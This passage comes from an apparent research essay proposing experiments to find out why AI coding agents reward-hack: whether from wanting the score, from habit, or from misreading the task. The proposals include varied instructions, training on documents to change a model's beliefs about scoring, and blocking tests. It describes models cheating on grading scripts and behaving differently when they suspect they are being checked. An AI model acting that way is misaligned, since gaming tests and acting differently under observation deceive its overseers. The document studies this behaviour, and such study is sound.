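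The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to read the records and couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. Their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour. The agents' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what drove them, for much the same reason that people can be wrong about their own motives.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

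Researchers could learn more by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the cheating continues.

| Why the model cheats | The user clearly forbids cheating | The model learns that nobody will record a score |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the score | Continues if it thinks cheating still scores well | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues |
| It misread the task | Stops | Continues |

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of its instructions that would suit the first test. The first tells a model to cheat whenever it can, and the second makes passing the grading script its only goal. The third is neutral, the fourth forbids cheating, and the fifth adds that only a dangerously misaligned AI would cheat so blatantly. A model that cheated because it misread the task should stop when the instructions forbid cheating. But a model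 that wants a high score might also stop if it suspects that the grader is checking for obedience.

The second test avoids this problem only if the model believes what it learns about the score. Telling the model may not be enough to convince it. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. Training the model on documents, as they did, is probably a better way to change its beliefs.

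The same method could give a model a choice like the woman's between her friend and her pill, in which it could either do a task well for a failing score or leave it undone for a perfect one. If the model chose the perfect score, researchers could then convince another copy that scores no longer affect how developers train or use it. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid modification should then stop choosing them.

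A version of Kamin's blocking experiment could test whether the order of learning matters. Researchers would reward a small model for helping users until it predicted the reward accurately, then add a visible sign of what the grader wanted. A second model would be trained with the sign from the start. If blocking protects the valuing of external things in AI systems, as it may in people, the sign should influence the first model less than the second when it conflicts with what the user needs. Researchers could also remove text about graders and reinforcement learning from some models' pretraining data.

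A model that passed all these tests might still not value anything outside itself, because it could be helping people out of habit. To find out, researchers would have to change what its help achieves. Suppose a model reminds a man every evening to take his medicine, then reads in his medical notes that the medicine has begun to harm him. It has no reason to think anyone is scoring it. A model acting from habit would still send the reminder. If the model warned him instead, it would be taking his health into account, though perhaps only because it had read about people who would do the same.
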